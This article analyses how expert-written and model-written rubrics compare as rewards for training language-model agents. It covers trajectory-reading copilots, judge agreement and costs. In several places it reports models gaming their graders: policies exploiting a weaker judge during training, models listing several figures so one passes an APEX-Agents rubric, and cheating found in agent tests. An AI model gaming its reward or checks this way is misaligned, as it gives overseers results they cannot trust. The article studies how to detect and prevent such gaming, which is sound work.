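| Experts | almost 2,000 | GLM 4.7 | Corporate law: 4.7% to 26.6% | Foody and colleagues, with Applied Compute | Expert-written tasks; custom training |
| Experts | 1,928 | Qwen3.5-397B | APEX-Agents: 16.1% to 27.3% | Mercor, with SkyRL | Expert-written tasks |
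| Experts | 900 | Qwen3-4B | MultiChallenge: 10.1 points | Surge AI | Expert-written data |
| Automated pipeline | – | GLM-5.3 Flash | Six benchmarks: 4.1 points on average | Paper Instruments | Access to the trained model |

Only the first three rows give a fair comparison. Mercor's 11-point gain on APEX-Agents and Ultramarine's 4-point gain on version 1.1 don't show that expert-written rubrics are nearly three times as good. The later version has different tasks and a stricter judge, and Ultramarine's base model started from a much higher score, with fewer easy mistakes left to correct.

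### The missing experiment

Researchers already know how to isolate the effect of a rubric's author. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang and colleagues trained three policies on real users' requests, keeping the judge fixed and changing only how the rubrics were written. *RubricArmor* (2026) did much the same with 2,000 requests. With its rubrics, the smallest policy's win rate on AlpacaEval was 6.6% higher than with the best rival method. But models wrote all the rubrics in these comparisons, as they did in Rubricon's training test. No one appears to have run such an experiment with expert-written rubrics on long professional tasks, where Foody's claim matters most.

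Mercor's 1,928 tasks would suit it well, because the expert-written rubrics already exist. The requests, files, judge and amount of training would stay the same in every run, and only the reward would change:

1. The experts' rubrics.
2. Rubrics that the policy writes before training, with access to the files but not to an expert's solution.
3. Rubrics that the strongest available model writes under the same conditions.
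4. Rubrics that the strongest model writes after reading an expert's solution.
5. The judge's overall rating, with no rubric.

If Foody is right, training on the policy's own rubrics should work little better than training on the judge's rating, and perhaps worse. Training on the strongest model's rubrics would test whether weaker policies are an exception. Training on rubrics written with access to an expert's solution would show whether the tie on HealthBench also holds for legal and financial work. A frontier developer would need one fewer run, because its policy would already be the strongest model available.

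*Health-SCORE* (2026), a study of reusable medical criteria, scored its trained models on doctors' rubrics instead of its own, to avoid testing them on the criteria used in training. In a comparison of expert-written and model-written rubrics, however, scoring on experts' rubrics would favour the policy trained on experts' rubrics if the same people wrote both. Other specialists should therefore compare the two policies' outputs without a rubric and without knowing which policy produced them. A second judge model would also be a useful check. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run in which training on 402 prompts with expert-curated criteria raised a model's score from 0.756 to 0.795, but the gain became inconclusive when a second judge marked the answers.

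Chance could also hide a large difference. If two trained policies each attempt APEX-Agents' 480 tasks once and succeed on about 27%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 5.6 points, assuming their results are independent. That is half of what Qwen3.5-397B gained in Mercor's run, so model-written rubrics could lose nearly half the benefit of training without the test detecting it. Repeated attempts at the same tasks would narrow the margin, and several training runs for each kind of rubric would show how much the result depends on luck. At the $500,000 Foody quoted for GLM 4.7, three runs of each kind would cost about $7.5 million in computing, but the smaller Qwen3.6-35B would be much cheaper.

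Such an experiment would still give the models some help from experts, who wrote the requests with checkable answers in mind. A model might write worse criteria for the vaguer requests that professionals send each other. On the other hand, every run would use the same number of tasks, although model-written rubrics are cheaper and a developer with a fixed budget could get many more of them. One further run should therefore add as many synthesised tasks as the cost of the experts' rubrics would buy.

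## How a copilot helps an expert read trajectories and write the rubric

An expert who writes a rubric has to know how the policy goes wrong, and finding out can take longer than writing the criteria. In the Sequoia talk, Foody said Mercor's copilot lets the expert "talk to the trajectory", but did not explain how. Other organisations have documented tools that do parts of the same job.

### A legal task and ten attempts at it

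One task in Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* asks a model to review the documents for a proposed acquisition involving a company called Prism. The model must write a memo on the deal's structure, risks and next steps, with specific evidence from the documents. Suppose a competition lawyer is creating this task with a copilot. The lawyer and the copilot are imaginary, but GLM-5.1, the open model that Harvey later trained, really made several of the mistakes they find.

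The lawyer starts with the request and the files. Foody says lawyers at Mercor write a scenario based on a project they worked on and outline its data room, the collection of documents behind a deal. A model can fill the data room with two hundred plausible emails, but the lawyer has to decide what a client would ask and which facts should make the problem hard. In this case, one such fact might be in an email about prices, hidden among routine ones.

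The lawyer also writes a reference answer. Experts did this for every task in *APEX-Agents* (2026), the paper on Mercor's benchmark, and graded their answers by hand against the rubric. This grading exposes any criterion that a correct answer would fail.

Next, the policy attempts the task ten times. In one attempt at the Prism memo, the untrained GLM-5.1 made 104 tool calls, which returned about 461,000 tokens (roughly 345,000 words). Reading all of that at an ordinary pace would take about 23 hours. The lawyer can skip most of it because it comes from files they already know, but the few steps that mattered could be anywhere.

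### Asking questions about a trajectory

The best-documented tool for finding those steps is Docent, from the AI research organisation Transluce. *Introducing Analysis Plans* (Transluce, 2026) describes how the user asks a coding agent such as Claude Code a question, and the agent writes a short program made up of query steps and reading steps. A query step selects material from the stored trajectories, like a database search. A reading step sends each selected item to a language model with a fixed prompt and collects the answers, with citations to specific passages. The user can inspect the program and approve the reading steps before they run.

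For the Prism memo, the copilot could first list which documents about prices the model opened in each attempt and what the memo said about them. It could then group the failures. The lawyer might follow a citation to the point where GLM-5.1 opened a market-data spreadsheet that returned more than 200,000 characters. The resulting memo focused on the wrong acquisition, which Harvey attributes to the model reading files too broadly.

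Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two trajectories is likely to report a difference even if there isn't one. It is safer to ask for the same fact about each trajectory separately and then compare the answers. Transluce also warns that models are more likely to invent an answer when the trajectory doesn't contain one. For example, the trajectory may not contain an answer to "Why did the policy ignore the email?" if the policy never mentioned the email.

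Transluce's *Docent Agent* notes that a step can cite only what it received directly, so a step that groups summaries can't cite the original passages. The lawyer has to go back to the earlier step to find them. There is also no passage to cite when the copilot reports that the policy never opened the email. A query step can check this by searching the tool calls for the file's name, whereas a reading step shows only that the language model found no sign of the email being opened.

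Some failures don't call for a rubric criterion. In the Prism attempt, GLM-5.1's script for producing the memo crashed, and about a tenth of its attempts at Harvey's tasks ran out of room for text. Transluce found a similar problem when it used Docent to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below GPT-5 Codex on a set of command-line tasks. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* reports that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for the older one. A copilot can separate technical failures like these from faults in the legal work, so the lawyer spends time only on the legal faults.

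Government evaluators read trajectories with similar tools. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) helped build an open-source one, Inspect Scout. CAISI, its American counterpart, describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* how it has used AI tools to find cheating in its own tests.

### From a failure to a criterion

Suppose seven of the ten memos predict higher prices after the merger without citing any document, as GLM-5.1's did. The copilot can count these memos and show the lawyer the sentences, but the lawyer has to decide whether the fault matters. For a client about to meet a competition authority, it may be the most serious fault in the memo, because the authority will want to see the evidence.

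The copilot then drafts a criterion. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on rubrics that change during training, gives a model instructions for this step. Each criterion must test one thing, have a pass-or-fail answer, and not penalize an error that another criterion already covers. A judge must be able to apply it from the trajectory alone, without specialist knowledge. The criterion must also name a mistake the agent made. If the model rewords the mistake as general good practice that the agent already follows, the criterion provides no training signal.

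Following these rules, the copilot might propose the criterion "Cites the Kinney–Thornbury email of 12 August 2024 as evidence about prices". The lawyer could accept this, but the criterion would fail a memo that proved the same point from another document. The copilot can search the data room for other such documents, and the lawyer can judge which are equally good evidence and add them to the criterion as alternatives.

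The lawyer should reject some of the copilot's proposals outright. For example, the copilot might suggest a criterion that requires the policy to read files in small portions, because opening the huge spreadsheet is the most noticeable event in the trajectory. But the client is paying for the memo, which can be sound even if the policy read more than it needed to.

The lawyer must also add requirements that none of the attempts bring to light. Competitors planning a merger generally have to keep sensitive price information from each other until the deal closes. If all ten memos omit this advice, comparing them won't reveal the gap, and a copilot with the same blind spot as the policy won't mention it. Foody's homework comparison therefore applies to the copilot as well. Lei (2026), in *Agent Eval Systems*, makes a related point for Mercor: a generic evaluator can check format and length,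 but can't reliably judge whether a business brief identifies the right risks. (Mercor sells the expertise that Lei says is missing.)

Finally, the lawyer sets the weights. In *PRBench* (2025), a collection of expert-written professional rubrics, weights run from −10 to 10. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), bankers wrote the rubrics and gave 10 points to a critical criterion and 1 to a nice-to-have. These rubrics average 150 criteria, while those in *APEX-Agents*, which also covers investment banking, average about four. Many of the banking tasks in APEX-Agents ask for a single figure, which is correct only if many earlier steps were correct. A copilot can save more typing on a list of 150 criteria, but it also gives the expert far more proposals to check.

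### Turning comments into criteria

Saying what is wrong with an attempt is often easier than writing a criterion. In *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026), people commented on agents' trajectories in ordinary language, and models turned the comments into metrics. GPT-4o splits each comment into separate points and finds the behaviour each point refers to. Another model, o3-mini, groups similar behaviours from many trajectories, and each group becomes a metric with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. The annotators, five of the paper's authors, needed less than five minutes per trajectory.

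A judge then applies the metrics to trajectories, and a model matches the judge's findings with the points in the human comments. *Coverage* is the share of human points that match a finding, and *redundancy* is the share of findings that match no human point. In one example, a person made two points and the judge had four findings, one of which matched a point, so coverage was 1/2 and redundancy was 3/4. The software looks for the set of metrics with the lowest redundancy among those with nearly the highest possible coverage.

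On four collections of agent tasks, the best coverage ranged from 60% to 88%, and it fell by less than five points on comments that the models hadn't used to create the metrics. But coverage can't reveal a requirement that every annotator overlooked. Redundant findings may still be correct, since a person who writes one comment on a long trajectory will leave things out. The metrics are also general, such as whether an agent clicks the right buttons. A law firm could use similar metrics to find mistakes that recur across its tasks, but someone would still have to supply the facts for each rubric.

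Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, produced a fixed list of this kind for coding agents. They had o3 and Claude Opus 4 look for behaviour that distinguished successful attempts from failures. Experts then merged, split and reworded the suggestions into 24 features, called Critic Rubrics. Thirteen concern the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the user. Most of the others describe the user's reaction, such as frustration or a request to undo the work.

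On two benchmarks, attempts with core mistakes such as insufficient testing succeeded 15 to 21 percentage points less often than attempts without them. The effects were weaker in real use, where the researchers measured success by whether users merged the code or how much of it survived. A copilot could use a list of these mistakes to decide which parts of a trajectory to show first, but the expert should not assume that every flagged behaviour harmed the result.

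### Checking that the judge applies the criteria

Once the lawyer has a draft rubric, a judge has to apply it as the lawyer intended. Before training GLM-5.1, Harvey and Applied Compute compared several judges on attempts at 50 legal tasks, with more than 2,500 criteria in total. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, agreed on over 95% of the criteria. Harvey and Applied Compute used those shared marks as the standard, and the much cheaper GPT-5 Mini matched more than 97% of them. The top judges also gave the same mark at least 98.9% of the time when they repeated the grading.

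Grading 16 criteria per call with GPT-5 Mini cost a fortieth as much as grading one criterion per call with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers cautiously chose four criteria per call for the final evaluations. At such prices, a copilot can rescore all ten attempts whenever the lawyer edits a criterion.

However, these figures measure how well models agree with each other, not with lawyers. The standard also leaves out the criteria on which the two strongest models disagreed. The wording of those criteria probably needs the most attention, so a copilot should show them to the lawyer first. High agreement is easier to reach when most marks are passes. If the sampled attempts met about 85% of the criteria, as GLM-5.1's did before training, a judge that passed everything would match the standard about 85% of the time.

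GLM-5.1 met 85.3% of the criteria before training and 91.3% after, as graded by GPT-5 Mini. A judge's mistakes can become more common during training, as GPT-4o-mini's did on medical answers, but Harvey does not report repeating the judge comparison on the trained model's work.

### Does the rubric rank attempts as an expert would?

Even if every mark is right, the total score can rank the attempts in the wrong order. Mercor looks for this problem through what Foody calls trajectory analysis. The company has the model it wants to improve attempt the task ten times, scores the attempts, and has people and automated systems check that the scores fit the task's purpose. The goal is for the rubric to rank attempts as human experts would.

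Foody named no measure of success, but Kendall's tau is a common form of rank correlation. Ten attempts form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If the rubric and the lawyer agree on the better attempt in 36 pairs and disagree in 9, then

τ = (36 − 9) / 45 = 0.6

A tau of −1 would mean the reverse order. But two rubrics with the same tau can have very different effects on training:

| Ranking | | | | | | | | | | |
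|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rubric A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Rubric B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Both rubrics disagree with the lawyer on nine pairs, so both have a tau of 0.6. Rubric A moves no attempt by more than two places. Rubric B orders the best nine attempts correctly but puts the worst attempt at the top. If its scores are evenly spaced, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +1.57, the highest in the group. A lawyer who has time to read only a few attempts should therefore start with the ones the rubric scored highest.

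Short rubrics also produce ties. Four criteria of equal weight allow only five totals, so at least five of the 45 pairs must tie. If ties count as neither agreement nor disagreement, tau can't exceed 40/45, or 0.89. Tau is also noisy with only ten attempts. Its standard deviation is about 0.25 when the two rankings are unrelated, so an average over many tasks is more informative than the figure for one.

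The lawyer should rank the attempts before seeing their scores. Microsoft's *Rubric refinement workflow* describes a tool for testing AI agents. The tool hides the AI's grades at first, because seeing them can bias human judgment. The person grades each answer from 1 to 5, gives reasons, and then compares the two sets of grades. An AI uses the differences to rewrite the rubric, and the person chooses whether to save the new version.

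Microsoft's measure of agreement suits training less well than tau does. For each answer, it is

alignment = 1 − |AI grade − human grade| / 4

Suppose the lawyer gives equal numbers of 2s, 3s and 4s, while the judge gives every answer a 3. Average alignment is 83%, which Microsoft classes as good, but a model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from the judge's scores because they are all equal.

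The policy's ten attempts may also be too similar to test a rubric well. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, human annotators made two to four solutions to each of 30 tasks, some more complete than others, and checked that the scores reflected the differences. *FinProBench* (2026) tests its financial rubrics on an expert's work and on weaker alternatives. A copilot could easily write weaker versions, for example by removing the evidence from a good Prism memo. The lawyer would still have to confirm that each one was worse in the intended way.

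### Why the check goes out of date

A rubric that passes trajectory analysis before training can still fail later. Suppose 1% of the policy's memos contain something the rubric wrongly rewards. A sample of ten will include none of these memos about 90% of the time, and the lawyer would have to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Training can then make the behaviour common. The policy may also learn new tricks during training, which no sample taken beforehand will contain.

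The scattergunning in APEX-Agents shows why testing a rubric only on good answers is not enough. Testing it on the experts' reference answers could confirm that the right figure passed, but could not reveal that a list of three figures including the right one would pass too. Mercor noticed the scattergunning about six months after the paper appeared and, as Bennett and colleagues report, removed or withheld the affected models' scores from its leaderboard while it revised the benchmark.

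Developers therefore need to keep analysing new attempts as training continues. Transluce says some users already monitor training attempts with Docent to find unwanted behaviour. A copilot could save the lawyer from rereading everything by picking out high-scoring attempts that differ from those the lawyer has already approved.

The lawyer's new comments can also lead to new criteria. Zhu and colleagues tested this with an agent that plays a puzzle game. They improved the agent by rewriting its prompt instead of training it. Before each of three stages, people commented on 18 of its attempts. The first two sets of comments led to five metrics each, and the third led to one more. The agent's success rate rose by about 20% but dipped in the last stage, when the agent began to overthink.

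### What data companies have documented

Mercor does not seem to have published a description of the copilot that Foody praised. Its job advertisement *Senior Fullstack Engineer, Studio Experience* describes Studio as the internal platform behind all of its teams' workflows. Lei describes an automated "fixer" that reads trajectories along with the verifiers' explanations, but it edits the agent's prompts and instructions, not the rubric. Labelbox's *Knowledge work rubrics for frontier RL* advertises live dashboards that show experts where models fail and why, though this is a sales claim rather than a measured result.

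Transluce built an agent into Docent to turn a vague description, such as "cheating", into precise instructions for a judge. The agent reads a sample of trajectories, drafts a rubric, asks the user about doubtful cases, and revises the draft when the user disagrees with the judge's marks. Each rubric is used to find one kind of behaviour across many trajectories, whereas a training rubric covers everything that matters in one task. Transluce no longer recommends the agent as a main way of working, and users now review and edit the reading steps directly.

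Foody has also described a simpler arrangement, in which the expert writes the rubric first and models comment afterwards. He said in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that this gives "a little bit of signal". Its advantage is that the models can't influence the expert's first draft. Tkachenko and colleagues would let experts revise a rubric between Rubricon's automatic stages, and they leave the best way to divide the work between people and AI to future research.

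## Whether experts with AI help write better criteria

A copilot is worth having if it helps an expert write a better rubric, or an equally good one in less time. The rubric should also be better than one the model writes alone, because otherwise the developer doesn't need the expert. Nobody seems to have compared experts alone, models alone and experts with copilots on training rubrics. The closest evidence comes from code review, fact-checking and text labelling, and from a few studies of people writing criteria.

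### Reviewing code with CriticGPT

In an early test of such teams, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out faults in code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good review should find. Experienced programmers then reviewed code, typically spending 50 minutes on each program. Raters compared reviews of the same program without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

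CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than the programmers did. On mistakes ChatGPT made by itself, raters preferred model-written reviews to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also flagged trivial points and nonexistent bugs much more often than people did.

Some programmers started with a review by CriticGPT, which they could edit. Their reviews were more thorough than those of programmers working alone, but not more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer false or trivial problems than CriticGPT, but more than programmers working alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. A lawyer who edited a draft rubric the same way would remove some wrong criteria but not add most of the missing ones.

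CriticGPT also found faults in some answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". People rechecked the answers it flagged, using its reviews, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors checked "flawless" answers without a review, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

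McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted reviews. They warn that a critic may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which could make training worse.

### Criteria that change during grading

People often don't know all their criteria until they see some answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), which tested EvalGen, a tool for checking the output of language models. GPT-4 suggests criteria, the user edits them and grades some outputs as good or bad, and the software keeps the automatic checks that best match those grades. Nine practitioners tried EvalGen on a model that extracted well-known names from tweets. Eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted.

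Participants' criteria still changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted the ones they had. Two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. One participant who had chosen criteria before grading said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

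This is a good reason to write a rubric with the policy's attempts at hand. In the Prism task, for example, the lawyer might not have thought to require evidence about prices before reading memos that gave none. But drift can also lower the standard. Changing "all" to "most" may correct an unreasonable rule, or it may excuse a mistake because the model makes it often. The lawyer could guard against this by listing the essential requirements before reading any attempts, and later giving a reason for each one they relax.

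Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic tool. For a task about product descriptions, the researchers chose four criteria, and EvalGen's checks caught 73% of the bad outputs. SPADE's nine checks caught only 49%, and both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good outputs. On a medical task, the two tools caught equally few bad outputs, but EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. A short list chosen by people did at least as well as a longer automatic one, though on only two tasks.

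In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for software that turns recorded consultations into medical notes. Canvas Medical, which makes the software, funded the work. For each case, a clinician compared three to five notes and picked the best and the worst before writing the criteria. A judge model scored each of those two notes three times, and the rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest.

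Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics passed. Some of the others may have been early drafts, and the judge may have been wrong to fail some. Even so, clinicians who had just decided which note was better often failed to write criteria that reproduced their decision. They found treatment plans and patients' emotions especially hard to turn into criteria.

### Twenty criteria under review

Suppose a model drafts a rubric with ten sound criteria and ten wrong ones, as in Foody's "half right and half wrong". A careful expert who keeps 95% of the sound criteria and removes 90% of the wrong ones leaves 9.5 sound and 1 wrong on average, so about 10% of the rubric is wrong. If a hurried expert keeps the same share of sound criteria but removes only 60% of the wrong ones, about 30% of the rubric is wrong.

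More reviewers can help. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, three experts voted on each proposed criterion, and it stayed if at least two voted to keep it. The table applies the same rule to the example, assuming the experts make mistakes independently.

| Reviewers | Sound criteria left | Wrong criteria left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 50% |
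| One careful expert | 9.5 | 1.0 | 10% |
| One hurried expert | 9.5 | 4.0 | 30% |
| Three careful experts | 9.9 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Three hurried experts | 9.9 | 3.5 | 26% |

Voting among three experts helps a lot when they are careful but very little when they are hurried. It would probably help less in practice, because a wrong criterion that sounds plausible to one expert may sound plausible to all three.

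Deleting criteria from a draft also can't add the ones it lacks. Suppose a task has fifteen requirements and the model's draft covers ten. An expert who writes a list before seeing the draft might include only nine, fewer than the model. But if the expert and the model tend to omit different requirements, the expert's list will contain about three of the five that the draft lacks, and the two lists together will cover about thirteen. Asking the expert for a list first is therefore better than asking only for a review, even when that list is less complete than the model's.

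Benchmark developers divide the work between experts and models in different ways. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a model drafts the rubric from the task and an expert's reference answer, an expert revises it, and at least one other expert reviews it. The reference answer gives the model much of what the expert thinks matters. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), the experts write first. A model then flags criteria that are ambiguous or combine several requirements, and an expert decides whether to keep, reword, split, merge or delete each one. Most rubrics needed two or three rounds. Using the model as a checker suits the wording faults that *RIFT* found in experts' rubrics, and the experts still decide what the rubric should require.

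Letting a model reword the criteria is riskier. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that agreement between human and model graders fell by 15% to 20% when a model expanded expert-written criteria with qualifiers and examples. But adding a few short, relevant examples to each criterion improved agreement.

Experts can also comment on the work and let a model write the criteria, as in *AutoLibra*. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly refines a rubric using experts' comments on passages of text. The refined rubrics covered more of the important criteria, but in some fields they also contained more unsuitable ones.

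### Accepting a draft too readily

Seeing a model's suggestion can change what a reviewer thinks. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this in a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions. On the main set of quotations, workers took about 54 seconds per item without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though the extra time may be due to the assisted workers also having to rate the suggestions.

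The suggestions made the workers more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the correct answers, the model's measured accuracy rose. The same could happen with rubrics. If a model drafts a benchmark's rubrics and experts approve most of the criteria, a later test of how well that model writes rubrics will partly compare the model with itself.

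An expert's approval can be a weak test of a generated rubric, even when the expert has worked independently. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three graders wrote their own rubrics for business-school cases before seeing the automatically generated ones. They always rated the generated rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable, but the automatic scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the graders' own scores. Asking an expert to rank some answers is therefore a stricter test than asking for approval.

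Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested which kinds of help avoid this problem. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The researchers then let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and had people vote on the other 280. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the voters could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found.

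Showing participants the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. The benefit also faded with practice, until the evidence no longer helped and the more leading kinds of help made participants less accurate. The participants were not trained fact-checkers, so experts might have needed less help from the start.

This suggests that a copilot should show the lawyer passages from the trajectory rather than conclusions about it. It also supports the order Foody described, in which the expert writes the rubric before models comment on it. *iRULER* (2026) reports an experiment on this kind of feedback, in which people who received scores with explanations wrote rubrics rated 86.3 on average, compared with 79.7 for those who received scores alone and 78.4 for ordinary written comments. A model rated the rubrics, so the differences may partly reflect its biases. The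 type of feedback did not significantly affect how long people took.

None of these experiments found that AI help saved time. Foody may still be right that a copilot saves time, because reading a long trajectory takes far more work than labelling a quotation.

### When the expert is wrong

Experts, whose judgment has served as the standard so far, also make mistakes. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which a leading specialist could finish in about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3. It seemed at first to have failed several more, but consultation with the physicists who had set those problems revealed subtle errors in their solutions, and in each case Astra's answer was correct.

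*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists examined 308 apparent model errors on six benchmarks. The question or reference answer was faulty in 194 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model had made a real mistake in only 19. Most of these cases came from questions that a strong model had seemed to fail, and such questions would naturally include many faulty ones. But the physicists also checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which expert researchers had written, and had to repair 29 and discard one.

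If a developer trained on such a question, every correct answer to it would lose reward. These errors matter more as the model improves. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 4% of tasks and the model is wrong on 30%, their mistakes are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. When the two disagree, the model is right about 9% of the time. If the model's error rate falls to 2% and the key stays the same, the model is right in about two thirds of disagreements. At that point, the developer should check the key when the two disagree, starting with tasks on which most of the model's attempts give the same "wrong" answer.

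Foody's argument also applies to experts. If measuring a model's work requires something more capable than the model, a physicist who calculates less reliably than Astra can't be the final authority on its calculations. But a model may outperform an expert at only part of the job. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist must also choose a worthwhile question and turn it into a calculation, and in their experience current agents are poor at judging which problems are interesting. A model might calculate market shares for the Prism memo more accurately than the lawyer, while the lawyer still knows better which figures a competition authority will ask about. The lawyer could decide what the rubric should check and how much each item should count, and have a model or a program calculate the correct figures.

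A person who is less accurate than an AI overall can still help on some cases. In the fact-checking experiment, people did worse than the AI on the full set, but on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI was right 60.5% of the time. Finding such cases depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy.

Some tasks have no single expert standard to match. Shah and colleagues had two clinicians and o3 each write a rubric for every medical case. With early versions of the note-writing software, the rankings of notes from the clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other (a Kendall's tau of 0.47 to 0.57) than with those from o3's (0.34 to 0.44). With later versions, o3's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' (0.42 to 0.46) about as much as the clinicians' agreed with each other (0.38 to 0.43).

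o3's rubrics became about as close to one clinician's view as another clinician's rubrics were. The paper attributes this partly to better model-written rubrics, but o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the notes had changed, not the rubrics. As the notes improved, their scores moved closer together, and the clinicians' rubrics agreed less about how to rank them. The similarity between o3's rubrics and the clinicians' views doesn't mean that o3's rubrics checked the right medical facts.

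### The cost of an expert's time

In the Sequoia talk, Foody gave $2,000 as an example price for a legal task. At that price, the 1,800 tasks in Mercor's GLM 4.7 run would cost $3.6 million, about seven times the $500,000 spent on computing. A copilot that saves experts' time could therefore save a developer a lot of money.

If three of the ten expert hours in Foody's $1,500 example go into writing the rubric and a copilot halves that time, the developer saves $225 per task, or $405,000 over 1,800 tasks. The developer could spend $270,000 of the savings to have a second expert work for an hour on each task, listing the requirements independently before seeing the draft. The rubrics would probably be better, and the total cost would still be lower.

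The saving is smaller for simpler tasks. Shah and colleagues' clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric, which cost about $29.50 at $100 an hour. The doctors in *ClinAlign*, who corrected GPT-5.1's drafts, averaged about five minutes per rubric. Correcting may well be faster than writing, but the tasks were different, and Shah's clinicians also had to compare several notes. A rubric from o3 cost about two cents, so a model's draft would add little to the cost in either case.

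### Expert feedback during training

Experts could also spend their time judging the policy's work during training instead of writing a rubric for every task beforehand. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model stood in for the expert, reviewing answers in detail and scoring them.

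Since real experts could not score every answer, a copy of the weaker model served as the routine judge. Training against this judge first raised the scores the expert gave, then lowered them as the policy learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Ye and Benton therefore periodically collected new expert reviews and used them to update the judge, either by rewriting the rubric in its instructions or by fine-tuning it. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 100% is the result when the expert scores every answer.

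| Judge | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| With a rubric revised from expert reviews | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on expert reviews | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Revising the rubric worked much less well than fine-tuning, and for Haiku it was no better than leaving the judge unchanged. For both models, most of the benefit came from the first rubric rather than later revisions. The expert's written explanations also mattered, because when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen's judge on the expert's scores without them, the policy began to exploit the judge within 200 training steps after every update.

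These rubrics were general guides to judging any story or plan, so the result is weak evidence about rubrics that contain the facts of a particular legal case. When Ye and Benton tried a separate rubric for each prompt, the policies improved little or not at all, but those rubrics came from only a few reviews each. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. A human expert may be less consistent than a Claude model.

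The method would still need many hours of human work. The story-writing run with revised rubrics used about 3,000 expert reviews, a fiftieth of the full number, so a twentieth would be about 7,500. At 15 minutes each and $150 an hour, those 7,500 reviews would cost about $280,000, the same as 140 legal tasks at Foody's price. In return, the experts would see what the policy was doing at each stage of training.
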